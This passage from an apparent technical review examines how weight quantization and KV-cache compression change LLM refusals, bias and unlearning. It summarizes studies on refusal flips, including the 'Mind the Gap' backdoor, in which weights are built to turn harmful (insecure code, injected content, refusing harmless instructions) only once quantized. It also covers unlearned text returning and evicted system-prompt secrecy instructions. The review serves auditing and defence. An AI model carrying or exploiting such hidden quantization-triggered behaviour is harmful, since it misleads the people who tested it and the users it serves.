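Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of forced-start replies by hand, without knowing which build wrote each reply. When these labels were weighted to represent all 562 requests, Qwen2.5-3B's shift was 19.4 points, three times the judge's figure. Most of the disagreement concerned unfinished replies. Kaya stopped every reply at 128 tokens, and 85% of the 4-bit build's replies reached that limit. Many began with something like a refusal, then started to comply before being cut off. Kaya counted a reply as harmful once it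 had clearly begun to comply, whereas the judge tended to require the harmful content itself. The direction of the shift is therefore more certain than its size. The human estimate has an interval of 6.0 to 33.4 points and rests on one person's labels.

The free-start result also calls for some caution, because Kaya chose the test after seeing a large effect in an earlier set of 200 prompts. Llama's compliance fell by 14.5 points on that set, so the effect held up fairly well on new prompts. But Qwen3-4B's compliance rose by 10.0 points on the first set and only 3.8 on the second, and the second increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests. An auditor who stopped at the first 200 prompts would have reported a large loss of safety in Qwen3-4B.

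A general loss of capability does not explain these results. At 4 bits, Llama lost the least predictive ability of the three models but had the largest shift with a free start. The MXFP4 format damaged prediction more than any other working format but barely changed Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start behavior. Kaya measured capability only by how well each build predicted the original model's harmless replies, so a test on practical tasks might give a different result.

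Llama's 4-bit build seems to have become more likely to refuse jailbreak-style requests whether or not they were harmful, rather than better at recognizing harm. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written in that style rose from 9.5% to 15.2%, while its rate on plain harmless requests stayed at about 17%. In Qwen3-4B, by contrast, refusals of harmless jailbreak-style requests fell from 21.0% to 12.4%. Kaya had not pre-registered this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the two main results.

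### Imitation rounding errors

To find out whether the shifts depended on the size of the rounding error or on its pattern, Kaya made artificial errors of the same size. Let W be one of the model's weight matrices and Ŵ its quantized version. The rounding error is then

E = Ŵ − W

Kaya left the models at 16 bits and added different versions of E to their weights. Adding E gives a copy of the quantized model, which checks that the method works. Subtracting it gives a "mirror" build, in which each weight moves as far as it does in quantization, but in the opposite direction. Three other builds shuffle the errors within each group of 64 weights, which keeps their values but changes their positions. Three more use random Gaussian noise, scaled so that the total error in each row of the matrix stays the same. The last two builds add half of E and twice E.

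| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| E | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| −E (mirror) | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| E, shuffled (three draws) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian noise (three draws) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| ½E | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| 2E | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The figures are changes in the share of harmful or fulfilled requests, in percentage points. Random errors produced average changes of +0.4 in Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 in Llama, both indistinguishable from zero. If refusal were simply fragile, these errors should have shifted each model in the same direction as real rounding. Reversing the rounding error reversed the estimated shift in both models. Neither reversed-error result is significant by itself, but each differs clearly from the result for real rounding.

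A simple approximation makes sense of this. Suppose that g lists how much the model's compliance would rise for a small increase in each weight. Adding a times the error then changes compliance by roughly

Δ(a) ≈ a · Σ gᵢEᵢ

The sum can be positive or negative, depending on whether the errors line up with g or against it. Reversing every error flips the sum's sign, and doubling every error doubles the sum. For random errors, the terms mostly cancel and the sum averages zero. The actual shifts were almost proportional to a, at 4.6 points per unit of error in Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 in Llama. Since g differs between models and E differs between builds, there is no reason to expect audits of different builds to agree.

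The experiment is less conclusive about whether real rounding errors affect compliance differently from random ones. Both real shifts were larger than all six random ones, but six draws is a small sample, and Kaya's margins of error account for variation between prompts but not between draws. One of the Gaussian draws raised Llama's compliance by 6.5 points, a significant shift. The shuffled errors lowered Llama's compliance by an average of 4.8 points, almost half the real effect, so Llama may also generally refuse more under this kind of disturbance. Kaya estimates that this could account for up to a third of Llama's shift.

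*Bits or permutations?* (2026) shows how comparing rounding with a single draw of random noise can mislead. A 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 35.1% on multiple-choice questions after 4-bit rounding. With random noise of a similar size, it scored 38.6% on one draw and 33.4% on another, so rounding looked worse than noise in the first comparison and better in the second.

Other quantization methods produce real errors with different patterns. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's (+1.0). The Q4_K_M format used by llama.cpp produced no significant shift in either model, though it changed the labels on 15.8% and 11.5% of prompts. Its larger number of bits does not explain this, because a round-to-nearest build of Qwen2.5-3B with the same 5.00 bits per weight still shifted by 4.1 points. The similarity between two methods' errors does not seem to predict the outcome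 either. In Llama, MXFP4's error had almost nothing in common with the round-to-nearest error (a cosine similarity of 0.07), yet MXFP4 lowered compliance by 16.0 points.

The build with half the error reduced Llama's compliance by 5.8 points, but it changed the model's predictions so little that an ordinary quality check would probably not detect the drop.

### What other noise experiments add

Kaya's review of earlier work cites two findings that seem to conflict. Peng and colleagues (2024) found that a model's average safety survives random changes to its weights up to a certain size, while Shahani and colleagues (2025) found that noise in the activations weakens it. Neither study matched its noise to a real rounding error.

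In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared noise and quantization in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured attack success on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and model quality by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised perplexity only from 8.3 to 9.0, but raised the attack success rate from 10.7% to 21.0%. The strongest random noise in the weights raised perplexity to 20.8, but attack success only to 16.7%. By two other ways of counting successful attacks, the strongest noise had a larger effect than rounding. On all three counts, however, rounding raised attack success more than a weaker level of noise that raised perplexity to 13.9. This is further evidence against the capability explanation, though the rounding and noise errors were not the same size. Noise in the activations had a stronger effect,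 but its size is uncertain because, at the highest noise level, one classifier counted 23.3% of attacks as successful and another counted 62.7%.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) used ordinary text to examine 802 compressed or disturbed copies of 19 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Copies whose next-token probabilities had moved equally far from the original's had also changed about the same share of its top choices, whether the cause was Gaussian noise or a real compression method. The distance therefore indicates roughly how many top choices change, but not whether the changes favor refusal.

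The model also strongly influences which inputs suffer. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, by Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), compared pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The methods tended to damage predictions on the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.82. These texts produced unusually small residual streams in the later layers of the original model. A normalization step then scaled those streams up relative to those of other texts, which also magnified the effect of errors in the weights that followed. This can be consistent with Kaya's finding that methods differ, because Chang and colleagues measured how much worse predictions became, while a refusal can change in either direction. Different methods could disturb the same requests, with one making refusal more likely and another making it less likely.

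### Changes along the refusal direction

Rounding might work by weakening the internal signal for refusal. Kaya measured how far each build's activations lay along the original model's refusal direction where the reply begins. The two main results fit this idea. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B moved away from refusal, the 4-bit Llama moved slightly toward it, and each one's mirror build moved the opposite way.

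The wider set of builds fits this pattern less well. One Gaussian build of Qwen2.5-3B moved almost as far from refusal as the real 4-bit build but did not comply significantly more often. The real build moved even further with a free start, yet its behavior there did not change. Llama's doubled-error build had the largest fall in compliance, but its activations moved in the direction that should have raised compliance. Across each model's builds, the measurement was only weakly linked to behavior, and in Qwen2.5-3B the link was not statistically significant.

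Checking whether the direction itself has changed is no more useful, since Kadadekar found it nearly intact in builds that had lost most of their refusals. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) reports that the directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B before and after quantization had a cosine similarity of 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.9647 at 4 bits. Two estimates from separate halves of the prompts, without quantization, had a similarity of 0.9820, so the 4-bit rotation is real but small. A more specific mechanism may apply to the KV cache, where *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, links lost refusals to the particular channels that carry them.

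### Narrow refusals flip first

Suppose again that quantization adds random error, with standard deviation σ, to a model's margin m, its score for refusing a request minus its score for complying. A refusal then flips with probability Φ(−m/σ), so refusals with the smallest margins should flip first. According to *QuantiBias*, σ roughly doubles with each bit removed, which makes it about 16 times as large at 4 bits as at 8 bits. A refusal that is 16 standard deviations from flipping at 8 bits is therefore only about one standard deviation from flipping at 4 bits.

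The best tests of this formula come from decisions other than refusal. Shewale and colleagues applied it to 30 combinations of reward model and 4-bit method. Between 89% and 100% of the preferences that changed had margins below 2σ, but the formula overestimated the number of changes every time. Within one family of models, the share of decisions with margins below 2σ fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0% at 8 billion. This is one reason to think larger models may hold up better, if the trend extends to refusals and to much larger sizes.

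Quantization tends to change the answers a model was least sure of. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), the original model gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions. These questions accounted for all the flips in one 8-bit build and 86% of those in an NVFP4 build. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) likewise predicts that quantization does most damage to the choices an agent makes by the narrowest margins. But large margins do not give complete protection. The NVFP4 build also changed 11 of the 18,125 answers in which the original had been at least 90% confident.

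Kaya summarizes more direct evidence on refusals from Razan and Shivam (2026), who compared real 4-bit errors with random weight noise using the margin at the first token. The refusals that broke were those with the smallest margins in the original model, but the noise formula predicted fewer of them than actually broke.

Kaya's results fit this idea. With no forced tokens, Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of requests at full precision and 4.3% at 4 bits. With two forced tokens, the rates were 10.9% and 17.6%. A compliant opening seems to move many requests closer to the boundary between refusal and compliance, where a rounding error can change the model's response.

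Random noise with a mean of zero cannot easily explain Llama's shift, however. Of the 67 jailbreak prompts on which the outcome changed, 54 went from compliance to refusal and only 13 went the other way. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) offer an account that allows for such one-sided changes in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. As *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) summarizes it, they found in 16 language models that quantization turns a margin m into roughly

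m′ = c·m + b

where c is usually below 1. The factor c shrinks every margin toward zero without changing any decision, but b moves them all in the same direction. Suppose c is 0.8 and b is +0.4. A request that the model was going to fulfil by a margin of 0.3 has m = −0.3, and its new margin is +0.16, so the model refuses. If b is −0.4 instead, a refusal with a margin of 0.3 becomes compliance with a margin of 0.16. Kaya's mirror builds suggest that the sign of b depends on the particular rounding error, though neither study tested this directly.

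*Sirius-Tiamat* fitted the same kind of line to a small model built to choose between options in a single pass. When fitted on half the test items, the line predicted the share of flips in the other half to within 1.3 percentage points at every bit width. Only 4% of items from the model's own kind of test had margins below 1, compared with 59% of items from public test sets, and the same compression changed a far larger share of the answers on the public sets.

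### Weights designed to change when quantized

A publisher can also deliberately prepare a model to behave well at full precision and badly once someone quantizes it. Egashira and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2024 with simpler rounding methods. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to GGUF, testing three models and nine variants of the format. The hidden behaviors included writing insecure code, inserting chosen content into replies and refusing harmless instructions. The effect was strongest for insecure code, at 88.7 percentage points.

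An honest person using standard software can still produce a harmful copy by quantizing such a model. Therefore, no safety test of the full-precision model can guarantee that the quantized version is safe.

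## Compressing the attention cache

Operators can leave a model's weights alone and still save a lot of memory by compressing the KV cache, the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. The cache grows with every token in a conversation, and each user needs a separate one. *Block-GTQ* (2026) gives figures for a typical model with about 70 billion parameters. It has 80 layers, each of which stores 8 keys and 8 values per token. Each key or value is a list of 128 numbers, at two bytes per number:

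2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB per token

A conversation of 128,000 tokens therefore needs a cache of about 40 GiB, slightly larger than the weights of such a model at 4.5 bits. The model also reads the whole cache for every new token, so a smaller cache can speed up replies and let each chip serve more users. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs* (Zhang, 2026) reports that one Nvidia H200 chip running Qwen2.5-72B handled 1.67 to 2.20 times as many requests per second with a 4-bit cache as with an 8-bit one.

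Rounding the weights puts one fixed error into the model, whereas rounding the cache makes new errors in every conversation. When a layer processes a token, it compares that token's query q with the key kᵢ of each earlier token and uses the results to average the values vᵢ:

aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d), and output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Here d is the length of a key. An error in a key changes how heavily the model weights that token, and an error in a value changes the information it takes from the token. These errors enter the computation every time the model attends to earlier tokens, whether in the system prompt, the user's request or the opening of its own reply.

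### Lost refusals and new ones

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, measured how quantizing the cache affects refusals in 11 chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 1,894 prompts: 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, 320 from HarmBench, 450 prompts that test over-refusal, 541 that test whether a model follows instructions, and 63 of their own. They kept the weights at 16 bits, but rounded each key and value and converted it back to 16 bits before the model used it. The WildGuard classifier labelled the replies and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 200.

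Their main measure is the conditional flip rate at b bits:

flip rate = (requests refused at 16 bits but fulfilled at b bits) / (requests refused at 16 bits)

The table gives AdvBench results for eight of the models.

| Model | Refusal rate, 16 bits | Refusal rate, 4 bits | Flip rate, 4 bits | Flip rate, 3 bits | Flip rate, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.0% | 10.0% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% |
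| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 61.9% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.7% | 72.7% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 93.1% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9% | 88.5% | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8% | 91.9% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 98.8% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 98.8% | 99.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

Qwen-2.5-7B breaks down at 6 bits on some tests, while Gemma-2-9B does not break down until 2 bits. No bit width below 8 is therefore safe for every model.

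Xu and colleagues emphasize Mistral-7B, which lost 15.2% of its refusals at 4 bits while its perplexity rose only from 5.22 to 5.37. They call this a silent failure, because an operator who checks only perplexity would miss it. But while Mistral lost 50 of its 328 refusals, it also gained about 44 new ones on requests it had previously fulfilled. The churn, meaning the share of all requests where the model switched between refusing and complying, was about 18%, but the overall refusal rate fell by only about one percentage point, much like Kaya's results with 4-bit weights. The 15.2% figure is a flip rate, which counts lost refusals and ignores new ones, so it makes any churn look like a loss of safety. Mixtral had a flip rate of 10.6%, yet its overall refusal rate did not change.

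Many of Mistral's decisions were probably borderline, since it refused only 63% of these requests to begin with. With a system prompt telling it to refuse harmful requests, its flip rate at 4 bits fell to 0.6%.

Qwen-2.5-7B did have a huge shift, but even a crude quality check would reject the build, because its perplexity rose from 6.5 to 1,803 at 6 bits and to about 45,000 at 4 bits. At 4 bits it also refused 97.2% of harmless prompts on the over-refusal test, up from 4.8%. A model that fulfils most harmful requests and refuses nearly all harmless ones is probably producing broken text that the classifier can't label sensibly. However, two human annotators were told to count nonsense as refusal, and their labels gave almost the same flip rate as the classifier's, so it is unclear how useful these replies would be to an attacker.

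Yi-1.5-9B at 3 bits is a better example of a loss that perplexity understates. Its refusal rate fell by 17 points, while its perplexity rose from 5.3 to 6.7.

### When channels share a scale

Each position in a key or value vector is called a channel, and some channels vary far more than others. If all the channels in a layer share one scale, the channel with the widest range makes the steps coarser for the rest, as an outlier does in a group of weights. If that range is 30, 4-bit quantization divides it into 15 steps of 2. A channel that varies by only 1 is then rounded to one or two levels and loses nearly all its information. If that channel had its own scale, its steps would be 1/15, or about 0.07.

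Xu and colleagues turn this into a formula. The average squared rounding error is about Δ²/12 for a step of size Δ, and the step is proportional to the range. Let R be the widest range in the layer, and let R_c be the range of a channel that matters for refusal. Separate scales then remove this share of the squared error in those channels:

1 − (average of R_c²) / R²

If the refusal channels have a range of 1 and the widest channel has a range of 30, separate scales remove 1 − 1/900, or 99.9%, of the error. If the refusal channels instead have a range of 27, separate scales remove only 19%.

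Most of the damage comes from the keys. Rounding only Qwen-2.5-7B's keys to 4 bits flipped 92.2% of its refusals, while rounding only its values flipped 0.6%. This fits with *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), which observes that keys have channels that are always large and values do not. *CarrierKV* (2026) likewise attributes most of the quality loss from NVFP4 caches to the keys.

Rounding both the keys and the values can make a model look safer than rounding the keys alone. In Llama-3.1-8B at 3 bits, rounding only the keys flipped 18 refusals, but rounding both flipped only 8. On 16 requests that flipped only when the keys alone were rounded, replies averaged 1,137 characters with rounded keys and 76 with both rounded. The shorter replies were mostly garbled, and the classifier counted them as refusals.

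A bolder claim is that refusal is 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding than the model's activations as a whole, supposedly because it depends on a few directions that carry little of the total signal, so the same noise obscures them sooner. If those directions carry α times the average energy per dimension, their signal-to-noise ratio is α times the overall one. The figure assumes that α lies between 0.001 and 0.01, but the researchers did not measure α. They did find that rounding errors along the refusal direction were 8.2 times larger in Qwen-2.5-7B than in Mistral-7B, but Qwen's total error was 4.5 times larger, which accounts for most of the difference.

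### Finding the right repair

To choose a repair, Xu and colleagues first round one layer's cache at a time to 3 bits and look for the layer that loses the most refusals. At that layer they compare a shared scale with a separate scale for each channel, and calculate the Per-Channel Reduction:

PCR = 1 − (flip rate with separate scales) / (flip rate with a shared scale)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, layer 0 lost 33 of 48 refusals with a shared scale and 15 with separate ones, so its PCR is 1 − 15/33, or 54.5%. The researchers also count how many other layers lose refusals when rounded alone, and use both results to infer which of three failure modes is present.

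| Failure mode | Test result | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wide channels crush the refusal channels | PCR above 70%, few sensitive layers | Give every 64 channels their own scale |
| The refusal channels are the wide ones | PCR below 30% | Keep the critical layers at 16 bits |
| Refusal is spread over many layers | Many sensitive layers | Keep several layers at 16 bits and use groups of 64 in the rest |

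Smaller quantization groups help when channels with a narrow range of values lose precision because they share a step size with a wide-range channel. They can't help much if the refusal channels already have the widest range, because those channels set the step size themselves. If many layers each contribute a little damage, fixing one layer leaves the damage from the others.

The repairs can work very well. Groups of 64 cut Gemma-2-9B's flip rate at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%. They barely lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's rate at 4 bits, from 90.3% to 88.2%, but keeping the first two of its 28 layers at 16 bits cut it to 1.9% and made the cache only 7% larger. Phi-3.5-mini's rate at 3 bits fell from 43.8% to 6.9%, but this required keeping 15 of its 32 layers at 16 bits, which made the cache 47% larger. Mistral-7B's rate only halved, to 7.3%. The procedure takes about 35 minutes on one graphics chip.

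The diagnosis is less reliable than the repairs. No model in the study had a reported PCR below 30%, so the second failure mode is still hypothetical. The paper sometimes treats Qwen-2.5-7B as an example of this mode, but that model's PCR depends on the prompts. On AdvBench it is 74.2%, and only two layers are highly sensitive, so the repair under the published rule would be groups of 64, which barely helped. The study also set its cutoffs using the same models it then tested. It did try the method on one new model, OLMo-2-7B, where groups of 64 cut the flip rate on 200 AdvBench requests from 58.0% to zero.

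An operator may do better to start with a more careful cache format, such as the published method KIVI, which gives each key channel its own scale, and then measure refusals directly. KIVI cut the flip rate from 90.3% to 13.8% for Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits and from 58.1% to 17.6% for Llama-3.1-8B at 2 bits. It did not raise the flip rate in any of the eight models tested. PCR did not reliably predict how much KIVI would help. For example, DeepSeek-7B has a PCR of 87.5% but recovered only 22% of its lost refusals at 2 bits.

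### Eight-bit caches in real serving software

Most of these results come from simulated rounding, but Xu and colleagues also ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM, a popular serving program, with two 8-bit floating-point formats. Besides a sign bit, fp8_e4m3 has four exponent bits, which set a number's rough size, and three mantissa bits, which set its precision. The fp8_e5m2 format has five exponent bits and two mantissa bits, so it covers a wider range less precisely. Between 16 and 32, e4m3 can store every second whole number and e5m2 only every fourth.

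The model refused 99 of 100 AdvBench requests with a 16-bit cache. Of the two 8-bit formats, e5m2 flipped 30 of these refusals (30.3%) and e4m3 flipped 7 (7.1%). In the simulation, 8 bits with evenly spaced levels had flipped only 0.2%, so the label "8-bit" is a poor guide to the risk. But the 100-request test was small and covered only the most fragile of the 11 models. Xu and colleagues call cache quantization a "production default" in their conference abstract, although vLLM's automatic setting kept the cache at 16 bits in their test.

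Zhang independently confirmed that this model breaks in vLLM, by measuring maths scores and perplexity instead of refusals. With an e4m3 cache, its score on 500 maths problems fell from 71.2% to 1.6%, and with vLLM's NVFP4 cache it fell to zero. In the other study, Qwen still refused 93% of harmful requests with e4m3, though it could hardly do maths with that cache in Zhang's. The two studies used different chips and versions of vLLM, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but they give little support to the idea that refusals fail first while everything else seems fine.

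Zhang's work also gives a more specific reason for Qwen's trouble. The Qwen2.5 models add a learned constant (a bias) to every key. In the first layer of a closely related model, the part that all keys share makes up 98% of a key's size. Tokens are distinguished by a small variation on top of this large constant, and coarse rounding removes that variation. For example, if a channel varies between 22.5 and 25.5, e5m2 rounds every value to 24, while e4m3 rounds them to 22, 24 or 26.

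With an e4m3 cache, keeping only layer 0 at 16 bits raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the first 200 maths problems from 1.5% to 72.0%. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that layer 0 is the model's weak point. As a control, Zhang tested two models that had both learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama, which has no such bias. Only the Qwen model collapsed.

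There is also a way to repair the keys without storing more. If μ is the average key, subtracting it from every key changes each comparison by the same amount:

q·(kᵢ − μ) = q·kᵢ − q·μ

The term q·μ is identical for every earlier token, so it cancels when the model calculates aᵢ. The rounding levels then only need to cover the differences between tokens. In Zhang's tests, this was the step that restored the performance of Qwen2.5-7B at 4 bits. Combined with a few other changes, including a 16-bit layer 0, it brought the maths score to 72.0%, as good as with a 16-bit cache. Zhang did not test whether refusals also recover.

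### Newer formats and missing tests

Tests of newer cache formats mostly measure quality, and those results look reassuring. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compared NVFP4 and FP8 caches on 35 benchmarks in a build with compressed weights. Median accuracy was 99.36% of the reference model's with NVFP4 and 99.52% with FP8. Zhang found no significant loss in maths for Phi-4 or the Llama-based reasoning model when using vLLM's standard NVFP4 cache. No published test appears to have measured refusals with an NVFP4 cache or repeated the FP8 refusal test on a second model.

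Some operators delete part of the cache instead of rounding it, a method called eviction. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) placed 2,048 tokens of harmless filler before each of 200 harmful requests, then kept only the first four tokens and the last 30% of the cache. Qwen2.5-3B still refused almost all the requests, but sometimes in different words. Its refusal rate was 99.0% before eviction and 99.5% after when measured by a classifier, but fell from 98.0% to 80.5% when measured by searching for stock refusal phrases. A human reviewer agreed with the classifier on 53 of the 56 disputed replies. On official HarmBench prompts, however, the classifier found a small drop, from 97.0% to 92.5%.

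Eviction can also discard the operator's instructions. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found that an instruction not to reveal the system prompt degraded faster than the other instructions, and that forcing the cache to keep that instruction's tokens helped.

The largest models with refusal results are Qwen-2.5-72B, Mixtral-8x7B (47 billion parameters in all) and Yi-1.5-34B. At 4 bits, none of their AdvBench refusal rates fell by more than one percentage point. This is encouraging, but none of the three is recent or a frontier model. Xu and colleagues did not test dedicated reasoning models, whose long chains of thought fill the cache with the model's own text. Their results also don't settle what happens in very long conversations. They added up to 8,192 tokens of filler and found no steady worsening, but they tested only two models this way, and many systems now accept far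 longer inputs.

The most important gap may be the effect of compressing both the cache and the weights, since an operator short of memory is likely to do both. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) suggests that the errors can compound. In a 27-billion-parameter model where only 16 of 64 layers keep a cache, an FP8 cache raised perplexity at 32,000 tokens by 0.13 with 16-bit weights and by 0.41 when the model ran at 4 bits. Calibrating the cache's scales, instead of leaving them at 1.0, removed 83% of the larger increase.

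## Effects of compression on bias, removed knowledge and agent conduct

A quantized model can still refuse harmful requests but behave worse in other ways than the version its developer tested. It may answer with stereotypes or reproduce text that the developer had trained it to forget. It may also make mistakes when it works as an agent, carrying out a task in several steps. Fewer studies cover these problems than cover refusal, and some examine kinds of compression other than quantization.

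### Bias

BBQ, a widely used bias test, includes questions about people from different social groups that can't be answered from the accompanying text, so the right answer is always "unknown". In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) put 12,148 of these questions, five times each, to three models with 3.8 to 7 billion parameters at several levels of precision. As precision fell from 16 to 3 bits, the average share of "unknown" answers dropped from 76.4% to 63.1%, and the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%.

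They also took the questions on which a model never chose the stereotype at 16 bits and counted how many drew at least one stereotyped answer at lower precision.

| Model | Newly biased, 8 bits | Newly biased, 4 bits | Newly biased, 3 bits | Rise in perplexity, 4 bits | Rise in perplexity, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
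| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |

Like the flip rate in the cache experiments, this count includes only changes for the worse. Questions that almost always drew a stereotyped answer at 16 bits did so less often at 3 bits, falling from 95.8% to 70.6%. The net rise of 6.7 points is therefore a better measure of the damage. Some of that rise may come from random guessing rather than bias, because a model that guesses among the three options picks the stereotype a third of the time. Only Mistral-7B at 3 bits picked the stereotype more often than chance.

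The larger Qwen3.6-27B showed no such decline in *QuantiBias*. Its accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions stayed near 97% from 16 bits down to about 1 bit, and it kept refusing about 98% of harmful requests. But it did less well on open-ended requests in eight languages. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, found a stereotype in 23.8% of answers at 5.2 bits per weight, 26.7% at 2.8 bits and 26.6% at 1.1 bits. A later article by Emilio Ferrara, who wrote the study, gives an example of these requests in which a landlord mentions that some tenants behind on rent are college students and others are middle-aged (Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*). The prompt doesn't ask for a generalization about either group.

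These figures show that a model can pass refusal and multiple-choice tests and still produce many stereotypes. It is unclear whether compression caused this, because Ferrara did not run the open-ended test on the original 16-bit model, which might do just as badly.

A second open-ended test, CEB, gives better evidence of an effect. The share of biased answers rose from 13.5% at 5.2 bits to 23.0% at 2.8 bits, with about 960 answers at each level. With a smaller judge model, Qwen3-8B, the share also rose, from 3.5% to 21.9%. But in five other model families, the differences between 8-bit and 2-bit builds were within the margin of error. The results also depend heavily on the choice of judge. An independent judge found no biased content in 10 of 48 answers from the 1-bit model that Qwen3-8B had marked as stereotyped.

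Asking Qwen3.6-27B to reason first roughly halved its rate of stereotyped answers, according to the smaller judge. The 4-bit build of Gemma-4-31B gave 18 stereotyped answers out of 480 whether or not it was asked to reason first.

*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) covers 13 benchmarks. According to Ferrara's summary, it found that aggressive quantization slightly increased stereotyping but made text less toxic. In one example, a 3-bit Llama model's insults about a man scored 0.34 for toxicity, compared with 0.99 for the original model's.

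### Forgotten text that comes back

Developers use machine unlearning to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous material from a model without retraining it from scratch. A common method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse to make the model less likely to produce the unwanted text. Used alone, it can wreck the model, so developers usually add a penalty for changing the model's behavior on other text.

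Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantization can restore knowledge that a model was trained to forget. They made 7-billion-parameter models forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels and then quantized them. With unlearning methods that protect other knowledge, the models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted material at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. AWQ and GPTQ did no better than round-to-nearest, but quantizing to 8 bits mostly preserved the unlearning.

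The percentage of removed knowledge that quantization restores depends on the baseline. In one test on the novels, 4-bit quantization raised the unlearned model's score for reciting the text from 13.0 to 75.6. The original model scored 99.8 at full precision but only 85.3 at 4 bits, so the quantized unlearned model reached 89% of the 4-bit original's score (75.6/85.3).

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that unlearning changes each weight too little to survive rounding. In their version of round-to-nearest, the gap between levels at N bits is

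Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

If the largest weight is 200, the levels are 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.56 apart at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33. The change survives at 8 bits, where the values round to about 29.7 and 32.8, but is lost at 4 bits, where both round to 25. If most weights lose their changes this way, the quantized unlearned model is nearly the same as the quantized original. Unlearning is especially vulnerable to this loss because developers keep the updates small to protect the model's other abilities. Three standard benchmarks use learning rates of 10⁻⁵ or lower, whereas Llama-3-8B's original training used a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴.

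This explanation is probably incomplete, because a weight that does cross a rounding boundary moves by a whole step, which partly makes up for the changes that vanish. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) add in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* that unlearning tends to settle on weights where forgetting works only within a narrow range, so even a small change to the weights can bring the text back. The model's other knowledge survives much larger changes.

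Each explanation suggests a fix. Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, makes larger updates but only to the parts of the model most involved in recalling the unwanted text. Wang and colleagues round the most sensitive weights during unlearning, so that the model learns to forget despite the rounding. They also update only selected layers. The table shows one of their comparisons, which used Llama-2-7B and the news articles. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the model's answers match the correct ones.

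| Build | Articles to forget | Articles to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Original, 4-bit | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Unlearned, 16-bit | 27.1 | 23.1 |
| Unlearned, 4-bit | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| Unlearned with SURE, 4-bit | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| Unlearned with simulated rounding, 4-bit | 33.0 | 38.9 |
| Trained without the articles, 4-bit | 36.0 | 46.5 |

Ordinary unlearning also destroyed more than half of the knowledge it was supposed to protect. Quantization brought back both that knowledge and the unwanted material, as one would expect if rounding erased most of the update. Wang and colleagues' method lowered the 4-bit model's score on the unwanted articles to that of a model that had never seen them, though the model still lost some other knowledge. SURE can do more damage to other knowledge. In one test on the novels, it cut the model's score on a general quiz from 6.7 to zero.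 Leaving the material out of training avoids the problem, since there is nothing for rounding to restore.

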